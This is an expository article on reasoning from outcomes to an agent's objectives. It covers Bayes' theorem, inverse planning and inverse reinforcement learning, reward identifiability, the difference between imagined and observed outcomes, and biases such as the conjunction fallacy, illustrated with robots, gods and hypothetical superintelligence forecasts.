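# Inferring a creator's values from observed or imagined outcomes

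## What the inference from outcome to values involves

Inferring a creator's values means reasoning from an outcome to the objectives of whoever or whatever brought it about. The creator may be a person, an AI system, a god or the maker of a simulated world. Its objectives are what it is trying to bring about, and when the creator is not human, people often call these its "values". People make such inferences about each other every day. The inferences are much harder when the creator is unlike anyone the observer has met, or when the outcome has not happened yet.

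In the simplest case, the observer can watch the agent act. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, consider a robot and a person working side by side, for instance to clear a table. The robot reaches toward a red object and a green one, and the person has to guess from the start of the movement which one it will grasp.

Religious thinkers have also tried to infer a creator's values from the world. In 1731 Thomas Bayes, the clergyman known for Bayes' theorem, published *Divine Benevolence*, a tract that tried to prove that God governs chiefly for the happiness of his creatures. Its full title, given in the reference entry *Bayes, Thomas*, states this aim. In the Majjhima Nikāya, an early Buddhist text, the Buddha argues that if a god created sentient beings, the pain they feel makes it likely that he is evil. Philosophers still argue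 over how much suffering counts against a good creator, a question known as the problem of evil.

The last case involves a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, which does not exist. One forecaster predicts that it would destroy humanity and concludes that it would care nothing for people. Another predicts that it would spare humanity and infers kinder values. Neither has observed such a system, and people disagree about what it would choose.

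### Backward inference and forward prediction

All these observers reason backward, from an outcome to the objectives of the agent that produced it. In forward prediction, the observer assumes an objective and works out what the agent would do. Dragan and Srinivasa take this distinction between "action-to-goal" and "goal-to-action" inference from psychology and illustrate it with coffee. Someone who sees a friend pour beans into a grinder infers that the friend wants coffee, while someone who already knows that the friend wants coffee predicts that the beans will go into the grinder.

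Inferring an objective from an outcome always involves forward predictions, one for each objective under consideration. Taking ground coffee beans as a sign that someone wants coffee assumes that a person who wanted coffee would probably grind some, and that a person who wanted tea probably would not. If tea drinkers ground coffee beans just as often, the ground beans would not be evidence that the person wanted coffee. Forward prediction can be done without any backward inference.

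Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people guess goals by running planning in reverse. Planning starts from a goal and a layout and produces actions, so an observer who sees the actions and the layout can work back to the goal. They showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals, A, B or C. In some mazes an unbroken wall stood in the way, and in others the wall had a gap.

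Viewers watched a dot go around a wall. When the wall was unbroken, they at first thought the dot was about equally likely to be heading for A or B, since going around was the shortest way to either. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much less likely at the same point, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The dot's path was identical in both cases, so the difference came from what viewers expected a dot heading for B to do.

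The best-fitting model, in which the agent occasionally changes its goal on the way, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings. This is good evidence about how people reason in small mazes, but much weaker evidence that they would be right about real agents, because the experimenters had told the viewers that each alien was pursuing a goal and had marked the possible goals on the screen.

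An outcome can fit a hypothesis very well and still lend it little support if it also fits the rival hypotheses. When the robot's hand reaches straight for the green object, it moves just as an observer who knew the goal would expect, but the early part of the motion may fit a reach for the red object almost as well. If the hand swings wide, away from the red object, the motion is less expected but makes the goal clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa call the first kind of motion predictable and the second legible.

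### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining these forward predictions. Its application to a creator dates from its publication in 1763, after Bayes's death. Richard Price, who wrote the covering letter, hoped that Bayes's essay would strengthen the argument from the order of the world to an intelligent cause.

An observer who uses it needs a prior probability for each hypothesis, which is how probable the hypothesis was before the outcome came into account, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the outcome if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood is the forward prediction. Out of these the observer calculates the posterior probability, which is how probable the hypothesis is in the light of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) recommends one form of the theorem for reasoning from effects to causes. With H for the hypothesis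 and E for the evidence, it reads:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a certain creator is benevolent. The observer then learns of an outcome that a benevolent creator would bring about with probability 0.9, and any other creator with probability 0.1. The probability that the creator is benevolent and brings about the outcome is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The probability that the creator is not benevolent and brings about the outcome is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. The total probability of the outcome is the sum of these, 0.26, and dividing 0.18 by 0.26 gives a posterior probability of about 0.69 that the creator is benevolent.

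The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. Of 1,000 such creators, 200 are benevolent, and 180 of those produce the outcome. Of the 800 who are not benevolent, 80 produce it. So 180 of the 260 creators who produce the outcome are benevolent.

The same update can be done with odds. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the creator is benevolent. The outcome is nine times as probable if the creator is benevolent as if it is not, so the new odds are 9 to 4. That factor of nine is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome supports benevolence. If a benevolent creator would still bring about the outcome with probability 0.9, but other creators would do so half the time, the posterior drops to 0.31. If other creators would also bring it about with probability 0.9, the observer learns nothing from the outcome and the posterior stays at 0.2.

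People often confuse the likelihood, which is the probability of an outcome given a hypothesis, with the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, about 57 percent of Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8 percent of Americans that age died that year. "A benevolent creator would very probably do this" is a claim about the likelihood, and it does not follow that a creator who does this is very probably benevolent.

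The 0.1 deserves as much scrutiny as the 0.9, because "not benevolent" covers several possible creators and the 0.1 is an average of their likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the observer initially gave 0.6 to an indifferent creator and 0.2 to a malevolent one, and these would produce the outcome with probabilities 0.12 and 0.04, the average is 0.1. The posteriors are then about 0.28 for indifference and 0.03 for malevolence. An observer who overlooks a possible creator that would readily have produced the outcome will set this average too low and be too confident of benevolence.

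The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people with different priors can still agree on likelihoods when they know how often such events occur if the hypothesis is true. Someone who has watched many robots knows these frequencies. Nobody has a sample of gods or superintelligences, so the likelihoods in those cases are as open to dispute as the priors.

### What an outcome depends on besides chance

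A creator's objectives, beliefs, abilities and constraints, along with luck, determine what it brings about. The observer wants to know the objectives but sees only the combined result of all these factors.

Beliefs are the easiest to forget. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. An observer can't tell which from the act alone, but the second explanation becomes the better one if the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies.

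Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built this problem into a simulation of pedestrians who choose among 24 places. Every place is open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe that a favorite is closed and go elsewhere. An observer who ignored this belief would conclude that they preferred the second place. When a pedestrian stops visiting a place they used to visit often, the observer has some evidence of such a belief. The evidence is good in the simulation because each pedestrian's tastes never change, but real people's tastes can. Doering and colleagues accept that any finite record of behavior fits many combinations of belief and desire. They could train and check their system only because they had set the pedestrians' beliefs and desires themselves.

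Abilities raise a similar difficulty, since an agent may fail to do something because it does not want to or because it cannot. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of squares to reach a goal. It made more wrong moves on larger and more cluttered grids. To learn why, they trained small classifiers to decode the model's internal activity into a map of where it represented itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map.

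That suggests that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than indifference to the goal. The figure is rough, though, because the classifiers identified only about 70 percent of squares correctly, and with just four possible moves, some wrong moves will suit a wrong map by luck.

Constraints are features of the situation, not the agent. A constraint can be a wall, as in the maze of Baker and colleagues, or a law, a deadline or a rival. The line between ability and constraint is sometimes a matter of convenience, but neither reveals an objective. A puzzle traditionally credited to Epicurus depends on the difference between objectives and ability, since a god who does not prevent evil may be unwilling or unable to do so. Believers who hold that God knows everything and can do anything possible have ruled out error and weakness, which leaves God's objectives as the explanation for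 nearly everything.

### A small formal model

To calculate likelihoods for an agent that acts step by step, researchers usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which represents an objective by assigning a number to each state or action. A discount factor may make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

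Picture a robot on a floor of nine squares. It starts at S, with a cup at C and a plant at P.

```
.  .  P
.  .  .
S  .  C
```

The states are the nine squares, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is. The reward function gives −1 for each move and +10 for reaching the cup, which ends the task. Rewards are not discounted. Going straight to the cup takes two moves and earns 8, and every detour earns less, so the best policy at S is to move right.

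If the +10 is now on the plant, the shortest route takes four moves, two right and two up in any order, so going right or up at S is equally good. We assume that the robot chooses between equally good moves with equal probability, as Arghal and colleagues do for the ideal agent in their grids.

An observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be after the cup or the plant, then sees it move right. The likelihood of that move is 1 if the robot is after the cup and 1/2 if it is after the plant, so the probability of the cup rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After a second move to the right, the likelihoods of the whole path are 1 and 1/4, and the probability of the cup rises to 0.8. The robot is now on the cup's square, but there is still a one in five chance that it is only passing through, which the observer can resolve by seeing whether it stops there.

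If the robot never erred, a first move up would have ruled out the cup at once. Baker and colleagues allow for error by modeling an agent that favors better actions but doesn't always take the best one, with a single parameter for how reliable it is. The less reliable the observer thinks the agent is, the weaker the evidence any one move provides for or against a goal. Their model still assumes that the agent knows the maze. An ordinary Markov decision process represents the agent's objectives with a reward function, and its abilities and constraints with the available actions and their effects, but it must be extended to represent false beliefs.

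Reinforcement learning trains a system to find a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the reward functions that make a given policy the best one and found that there are many, even when the observer knows the whole policy. Ramachandran and Amir assign a probability to each reward function by combining prior knowledge with the observed actions, which is the calculation about the cup and the plant on a larger scale.

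### The questions to ask, in order

To assess an argument from an outcome to a creator's values, a reader can first ask whether somebody observed the outcome or only imagined it. The reader can then consider which other objectives would have led to the same result, and whether a mistake, a false belief or a side effect could have produced it. It also helps to identify what the argument assumes a creator with each objective would do, and whether anything apart from the outcome supports those assumptions. After answering these questions as far as possible, the reader can ask how much more probable the outcome is under one objective than under the others, and whether the creator might have had reasons that the observer can't see. If the comparison favors one objective, a further question is whether that objective would still guide the creator in circumstances that nobody has observed.

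## Separating observed outcomes from imagined ones

An imagined outcome, one that somebody has supposed or forecast but nobody has observed, is not evidence about a creator's values. "The creator would spare its enemies, so it is probably benevolent" rests on an imagined outcome, although it looks much like "the creator spared its enemies, so it is probably benevolent", which rests on a reported event.

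An outcome can count as observed through a witness's report or a computer log, as long as that record would probably have been different if the outcome had not occurred. An AI system's answer to a made-up test scenario is also an observed outcome, because the system really gave that answer. If a researcher only guesses what the system would answer, the outcome is imagined.

### Why an imagined outcome is not evidence

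In the earlier example, learning of an outcome raised the probability that a creator was benevolent from 0.2 to 0.69, because a benevolent creator would produce that outcome with probability 0.9 and any other creator with probability 0.1.

If the observer only imagines the creator causing the outcome, all they learn is that they imagined it. The creator's values didn't influence what the observer imagined, so imagining this outcome was equally probable whether or not the creator is benevolent. If the observer starts with a 0.2 probability of benevolence, and the probability of imagining the outcome is 0.5 in both cases, the updated probability of benevolence is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which is unchanged. Replacing 0.5 with any other number gives the same answer, as long as it is the same in both cases.

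| What the observer learns | Probability if benevolent | Probability if not | Posterior for benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome happened | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| The outcome did not happen | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| The observer imagined the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The conditional claim "if this happened, the creator would probably be benevolent" is still true. It follows from the prior of 0.2 and the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, so the observer could have worked it out before imagining anything. But the observer can conclude that the creator is probably benevolent only if the outcome happens and the observer sees it. On these numbers, the outcome has a 0.26 chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, which has a 0.74 chance, the probability of benevolence falls to 0.03. Weighting the two possible posteriors by these chances gives 0.2 again. In general, considering all the possible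 outcomes in advance gives an observer no reason to raise or lower the probability until one of them is observed.

An observer who counted imagined outcomes as evidence would get absurd results. Imagining the outcome once would raise the probability of benevolence from 0.2 to 0.69, a second time would raise it to 0.95, and a third to over 0.99. Someone who chose to imagine the creator withholding the outcome would lower the probability from 0.2 to 0.03 the first time.

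What people imagine sometimes does depend on the agent. Suppose a man who has lived with his sister for thirty years pictures her winning the lottery and giving the money away. Her past generosity has shaped that picture, so a stranger who hears about it learns something about her. The brother doesn't, because he has already seen her generosity and would be counting it twice. While imagining, he may notice a connection he had missed, and he should then change his mind, but that connection follows from things he already knew.

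According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, the main philosophical puzzle about thought experiments is how anyone can learn about reality just by thinking. The philosopher of science John Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, answers that thought experiments in science are "merely picturesque argumentation". They can be reliable, but only in the way that arguments can. In an earlier paper, *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002), Norton presents pairs of thought experiments that lead to opposite conclusions, which shows that at least some of them go wrong. If Norton is right, we should look for the premises that produced an imagined outcome. When the outcome is an agent's action, one of those premises is usually about what the agent wants.

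### The circular argument

That premise becomes a serious problem when somebody assumes what an agent values, derives an outcome from the assumption, and then infers the same values from the outcome. Before the robot on its floor of nine squares has moved, an observer might assume that it wants the cup and work out that it would go right twice and stop. The observer then reasons that a robot that goes right twice and stops at the cup evidently wants the cup. Each step is reasonable, but the observer hasn't seen the robot move. An observer who had assumed that it wanted the plant could have concluded by the same steps that it wanted the plant. Repeating the argument with a different assumption is a good test for circularity, because a circular argument will conclude with whatever values it assumed.

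Circular reasoning is harder to spot when it involves a good story. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal and kill, and he calls this strong proof that nobody is just willingly. But nobody has observed a just man with such a ring. Glaucon's prediction rests on the belief that only the fear of getting caught keeps the just man honest, which is the conclusion he was supposed to prove. A forecast that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity is similarly circular as evidence of its indifference if the forecaster assumed that indifference to make the forecast.

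The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State* (1748), attacked a version of this inference that starts from a real observation. People look at the world, infer a god, credit that god with more goodness than the world displays, and then use the extra goodness to predict things nobody has seen, such as an afterlife in which everyone gets what they deserve. Hume presents the argument as a friend's and compares the inference to weighing something on a balance. If a pan holding ten ounces rises, the other pan must hold more than ten ounces, but that is no reason to think it holds more than a hundred.

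Hume allows some inferences to go beyond the observed outcome. Someone who sees a half-finished building can expect the builders to finish it, because long experience of people and their projects supports the prediction. That experience is additional evidence, so the argument is not circular. But Hume objects that nobody has comparable experience of gods.

### What imagined outcomes are good for

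An observer can use imagined outcomes to state in advance what each hypothesis predicts. In the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, viewers relied on the prediction that a dot heading for B would go through the gap in the wall. No dot went through the gap, but the viewers used that imagined path to interpret the one they saw.

It helps to estimate how often other creators would bring about an outcome before seeing the creator's outcome. An observer who makes the estimate afterward might put it at 0.05 instead of 0.1. Nobody would notice the difference, but it would raise the posterior for benevolence from 0.69 to 0.82.

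Imagined outcomes can also help refute a hypothesis if its predictions conflict with known facts. Suppose somebody suggests that a chess program is trying to make its games last as long as possible. If we imagine such a program one move away from giving checkmate, we would expect it to play a different move. If the records show that the program gives checkmate whenever it can, the suggestion is wrong. The evidence comes from the real games, and the imagined game helps us decide what to look for in them. If the hypothesis only made the facts unlikely, they would count against it without ruling it out.

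Imagined outcomes can also help identify which assumption a conclusion rests on. Glaucon's ring is useful for this, though it fails as a proof. It removes the just man's risk of getting caught and changes nothing else about him. If one person thinks he would steal with the ring and another thinks he wouldn't, they can see that they disagree about whether anything besides fear restrains him. They could then observe how people behave when they believe nobody is watching.

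The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, give a similar list of uses for scenarios, which are detailed stories about how something might happen. Scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help set limits on its probability. But Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying mainly on scenarios to judge probabilities can lead to serious errors.

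### How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll's instructions had no bearing on how the country would vote, so the students were making the mistake described above. Asking some students to also explain the victory they imagined made no further difference.

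In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Imagining an event evidently doesn't affect every judgment about it.

Explaining a hypothetical event in someone's life can make it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Afterwards, the participants thought the event was more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Imagining an event can also change behavior. *Imagining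 Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) recounts a study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

A common explanation is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic. If so, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely, and Sherman and colleagues argue that it can. An observer of an unfamiliar creator, such as a god or a machine, may find human motives like revenge or mercy easy to imagine and give too little weight to objectives that no human has.

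In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed the experiments and offered a different account. People who explain or imagine something temporarily assume that it is true, then ask how well it accounts for what they know. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, so they gain confidence in the hypothesis at the expense of its rivals. In Bayesian terms, they consider how well the evidence fits one hypothesis and neglect how well it fits the others. If Koehler is right, arguing for a while as though a creator were malevolent would make its malevolence seem more probable, even without vivid imagery.

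Emotion also seems to affect how much repeated imagining makes an event feel plausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine 90 future encounters, each with a familiar person, place and object. The next day the students imagined half of the encounters four times and the rest once, and rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. For unpleasant encounters, the average rating rose from 2.27 after one repetition to 2.77 after four. For pleasant ones it rose from 2.47 to 2.81. For neutral ones it rose from 2.66 to 2.79, a change small enough to be chance. These are ratings of everyday meetings by a small group of students, but if the result holds more widely, people who keep imagining a frightening outcome will come to find it more plausible without having learned anything new about it.

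Imagining an event does not always change how people see a threat. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, asked 85 people at a Norwegian university to imagine specific episodes, such as driving into a flooded road, and another 85 to think about climate change in general terms. The groups rated the risks nearly the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average for floods was 4.75 in the first group and 4.89 in the second. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, on terrorist attacks, also found no difference. These results are weaker evidence against Carroll's than they appear, because participants in the climate study rated how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods. That is mostly a question about how bad floods are, and someone could imagine a flood, come to think it more likely and still give the same answer.

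### Why detailed scenarios persuade

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable, even though the detail can't raise its probability. Every world in which both A and B happen is a world in which B happens, so "A and B" can't be more probable than B alone. Judging it to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14 percent for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47 percent for a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2 percent for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned over 1,000 people,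 and 3.1 percent for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

In another of their experiments, 171 students read about a businessman, Mr. P., who had a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. For half of them, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". The other half read that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The share who ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict was 23 percent without the motive and 50 percent with it. Naming the motive makes the claim narrower, since he could also have killed for revenge or in self-defense. The story about a creator's secret purpose may also be persuasive because it supplies a motive.

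Tversky and Kahneman think that people confuse the probability of the whole story with the probability of its ending given its beginning. Relations might well collapse *if* Russia invaded Poland, and that higher probability raises people's estimate that both events will happen. A long chain of likely steps misleads in a similar way. If a scenario has five steps and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of about 0.33.

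The Istanbul forecasts depended on which version of the story each forecaster read, although no forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, and so had good reason to give higher estimates. In that case, the others had left that route out of their estimates.

Some critics blame the form of the question. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases can disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found ways of asking that reduced the errors. Jason Collins describes the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. But it is hard to ask about a creator in terms of frequencies, since there is no population of similar creators to count.

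In three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that people who explained two possible outcomes of an event made less biased judgments than people who explained one. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Their evidence suggests that explaining an alternative prompts people to think of others.

But imagining more scenarios can also make estimates worse. Econlib (2006) summarizes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine various futures for Canada, including several ways in which it might break up. The probabilities they gave to the possible futures added up to about 100 percent before the exercise and 158 percent on average afterwards. They also raised their estimates for events that did not happen. Open-minded experts on the subject were the worst affected.

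The difference may come from how people gave their answers. Hirt and Markman's participants had to weigh the outcomes against each other, while Tetlock's could raise the probability of one scenario without lowering another's. An observer imagining what several kinds of creator would do can avoid inflating the probabilities this way by giving each kind a probability, including "something I haven't thought of", and making the total 100 percent.

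## Finding the objectives that would produce the same behavior

Different objectives can lead an agent to behave in exactly the same way, so we can't tell them apart by observing more of that behavior. An objective is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set of possible objectives.

To find out which objectives can be identified from behavior, researchers assume that the observer knows how the environment works and sees the agent's whole policy. They also assume that the agent is perfectly rational, or errs only in a way that the observer understands. Any uncertainty that remains under these assumptions also remains for real observers, who have less information and watch agents that make other kinds of mistakes.

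### Rewards that fit any behavior

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when a reward function makes a policy optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more. In every state, the policy's action must bring at least as much expected reward, counting everything that follows, as taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. A constant reward always passes this test. If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, all policies earn the same, so all of them are optimal. (If the agent can end its task early, the constant has to be zero. A robot that loses 1 for every move does best to finish quickly.)

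An observer can therefore explain any behavior by supposing that the agent is indifferent to everything and just happens to act this way. By Bayes' theorem, the behavior is evidence against this explanation, because an indifferent agent could just as well have done something else. On the floor of nine squares, an indifferent robot that picks among the four moves at random would go right twice with probability 1/16, while a robot that wants the cup would certainly do so.

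Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Suppose the reward is 0 for the action the agent actually takes and −1 for any other. Under this reward, the agent wants only to act as it does, and its behavior has a likelihood of 1. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions a similar reward function. An observer can reject such an objective only by giving it a low prior probability.

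*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B or dislike A.

Since many reward functions fit the same behavior, IRL methods need a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards may change over time, and one of their methods picks the explanation with the fewest changes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule. These rules may be sensible, but they add assumptions about the agent that its behavior does not support or refute.

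### Rescaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. A robot that gets +10 for the cup and −1 for each move behaves just like one that gets +1,000 and −100. So a perfectly rational agent's behavior can show how much it wants one thing compared with another, but not how strongly it wants anything in absolute terms.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which turns a reward function R into a new one, R':

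R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a move, s' is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ is any rule that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves.

We can check that the best policy stays the same by following the robot from S to the cup, with γ = 0.9. Under R, the last move gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. Suppose the square between S and the cup has a potential of 8, and every other square has a potential of 0. Moving from S to the middle square then gives −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and moving from there to the cup gives 9 − 8 = 1.

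| Route from S | Total under R | Total under R' |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.10 | 6.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 7.10 |
| Right, down into the wall, right | −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39 | 6.2 − 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.39 |
| Right, left, right, right | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 = 3.85 | 6.2 − 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 6.2 + 0.729 × 1 = 3.85 |
| Up, right, right, down | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 = 3.85 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 = 3.85 |

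The totals agree because the robot loses the same amount by leaving the middle square as it gains by entering it. Over a whole route, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting square. If S had a potential of 3, every route from S would earn 3 less, and the ranking would stay the same.

The two reward functions nevertheless suggest very different robots. Under R, the robot wants the cup and crosses the middle square to get there. Under R', it gets 6.2 for reaching the middle square and only 1 for reaching the cup, so it seems to want the square and hardly care about the cup. Nobody could tell which function is right by watching the robot move around this floor.

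*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proved that potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, and that any change other than shaping and rescaling alters the best policy in some environments. If the observer knows which environment the agent is in, many more changes leave the best policy the same. For instance, if the robot never bumps into walls anyway, a penalty of 50 for doing so wouldn't change its behavior.

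### Agents that choose with some randomness

A perfectly rational agent takes the best action whether it is slightly or far better than the next one. A noisy agent, like those Baker and colleagues modeled, sometimes errs, so how often it chooses each action is evidence of how much better one action is than another.

In a common version of this model, the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward and entropy bonus it expects if it takes that action and keeps choosing this way afterwards. Its choices are nearly random when λ is large and become perfectly rational as λ approaches zero.

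Economists have long used another model, called dynamic discrete choice, in which every option comes with a small random bonus that only the agent can see, such as one from a passing mood. The agent takes whichever option is best at that moment. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with matching settings, the two models predict exactly the same choices, so someone watching the agent can't tell whether it likes variety or has changing private reasons.

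A constant reward no longer fits every policy, because a noisy agent indifferent to everything would choose all its options equally often. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain that the constant-reward example has given the false impression that reward functions are never identifiable.

But Cao and colleagues proved that a great deal remains open even for noisy agents. Take an observed policy π that gives every action some chance, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function f that would lead the agent to follow π while v was the true value of each state, meaning the total the agent expects from that state onward, including the entropy bonus:

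f(s, a) = λ log π(a given s) − γ Σ T(s' given s, a) v(s') + v(s)

The first term is higher the more often the agent takes action a in state s. The second term subtracts the average value of the next state, weighted by the probability T of reaching each s' and discounted by γ. It is subtracted because an agent may choose an action often for what comes afterwards, which is not part of the immediate reward. The last term adds the value of the present state, which is the same for all the actions available there and makes the totals consistent with v.

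Imagine a hallway with a left door to a garden and a right door to a kitchen. The agent takes the left door 80 percent of the time. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9, and let the hallway have a value of 0. The observer may choose any values for the two rooms:

| Value of garden | Value of kitchen | Reward for left door | Reward for right door | What the agent seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | It prefers using the left door, and the rooms don't matter |
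| 5 | 0 | −4.72 | −1.61 | It dislikes the left door but puts up with it to reach the garden |
| 0 | 5 | −0.22 | −6.11 | It would like to be in the kitchen but can't stand the right door |

All three explanations predict that the agent will take the left door exactly 80 percent of the time, so the observer can't tell what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants because it leads to something later. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods resolve this ambiguity by implicitly treating all states as equally valuable, which amounts to assuming that the agent never thinks ahead.

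With nine squares and four moves in each, a reward function consists of 36 numbers. The policy supplies only 27 independent numbers, three for each square, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. The nine missing numbers are the values of the nine squares. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended such results from small grids to environments with infinitely many states and actions, like the positions and movements of a robot arm.

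An observer can recover some of the missing information when the agent has a deadline. Kim and colleagues consider noisy agents that make a fixed number of moves, always start in the same place and have rewards that don't change over time. If each action has only one possible result, the probability of each path depends only on its total reward. An observer who knows how often the agent takes every path can then work out how much more the agent values one path than another, which Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability.

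Strong identifiability requires that the observer can work out the reward for each action in each state, up to a constant. The agent's possible paths must differ enough for the observer to solve for these rewards, as with simultaneous equations. If every path passes through the same doorway exactly once, the observer can't tell how much reward the agent gets from the doorway.

When chance determines what happens to an agent, its behavior may give no evidence of its objective. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the agent's actions have no effect on which state it enters next. One state gives 10 more reward than the others, but the agent can't do anything to reach it, so it behaves as it would if all states were equally good.

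### Watching the same agent in different circumstances

The observer in the hallway could learn more if somebody swapped the rooms, so that the left door led to the kitchen and the right door led to the garden. If the agent still took the left door 80 percent of the time, it would evidently care about the door. If it took the right door 80 percent of the time, it would evidently care about the garden.

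Suppose that after the swap it takes each door half the time, and that each room is worth as much to it as before. Before the swap, the left door was four times as likely as the right one, so its total advantage was log 4, or 1.39. After the swap, that advantage is log 1, or 0. The left door's contribution stays the same, while the garden's moves to the right door. The door and the garden must therefore each contribute half of 1.39, or about 0.69.

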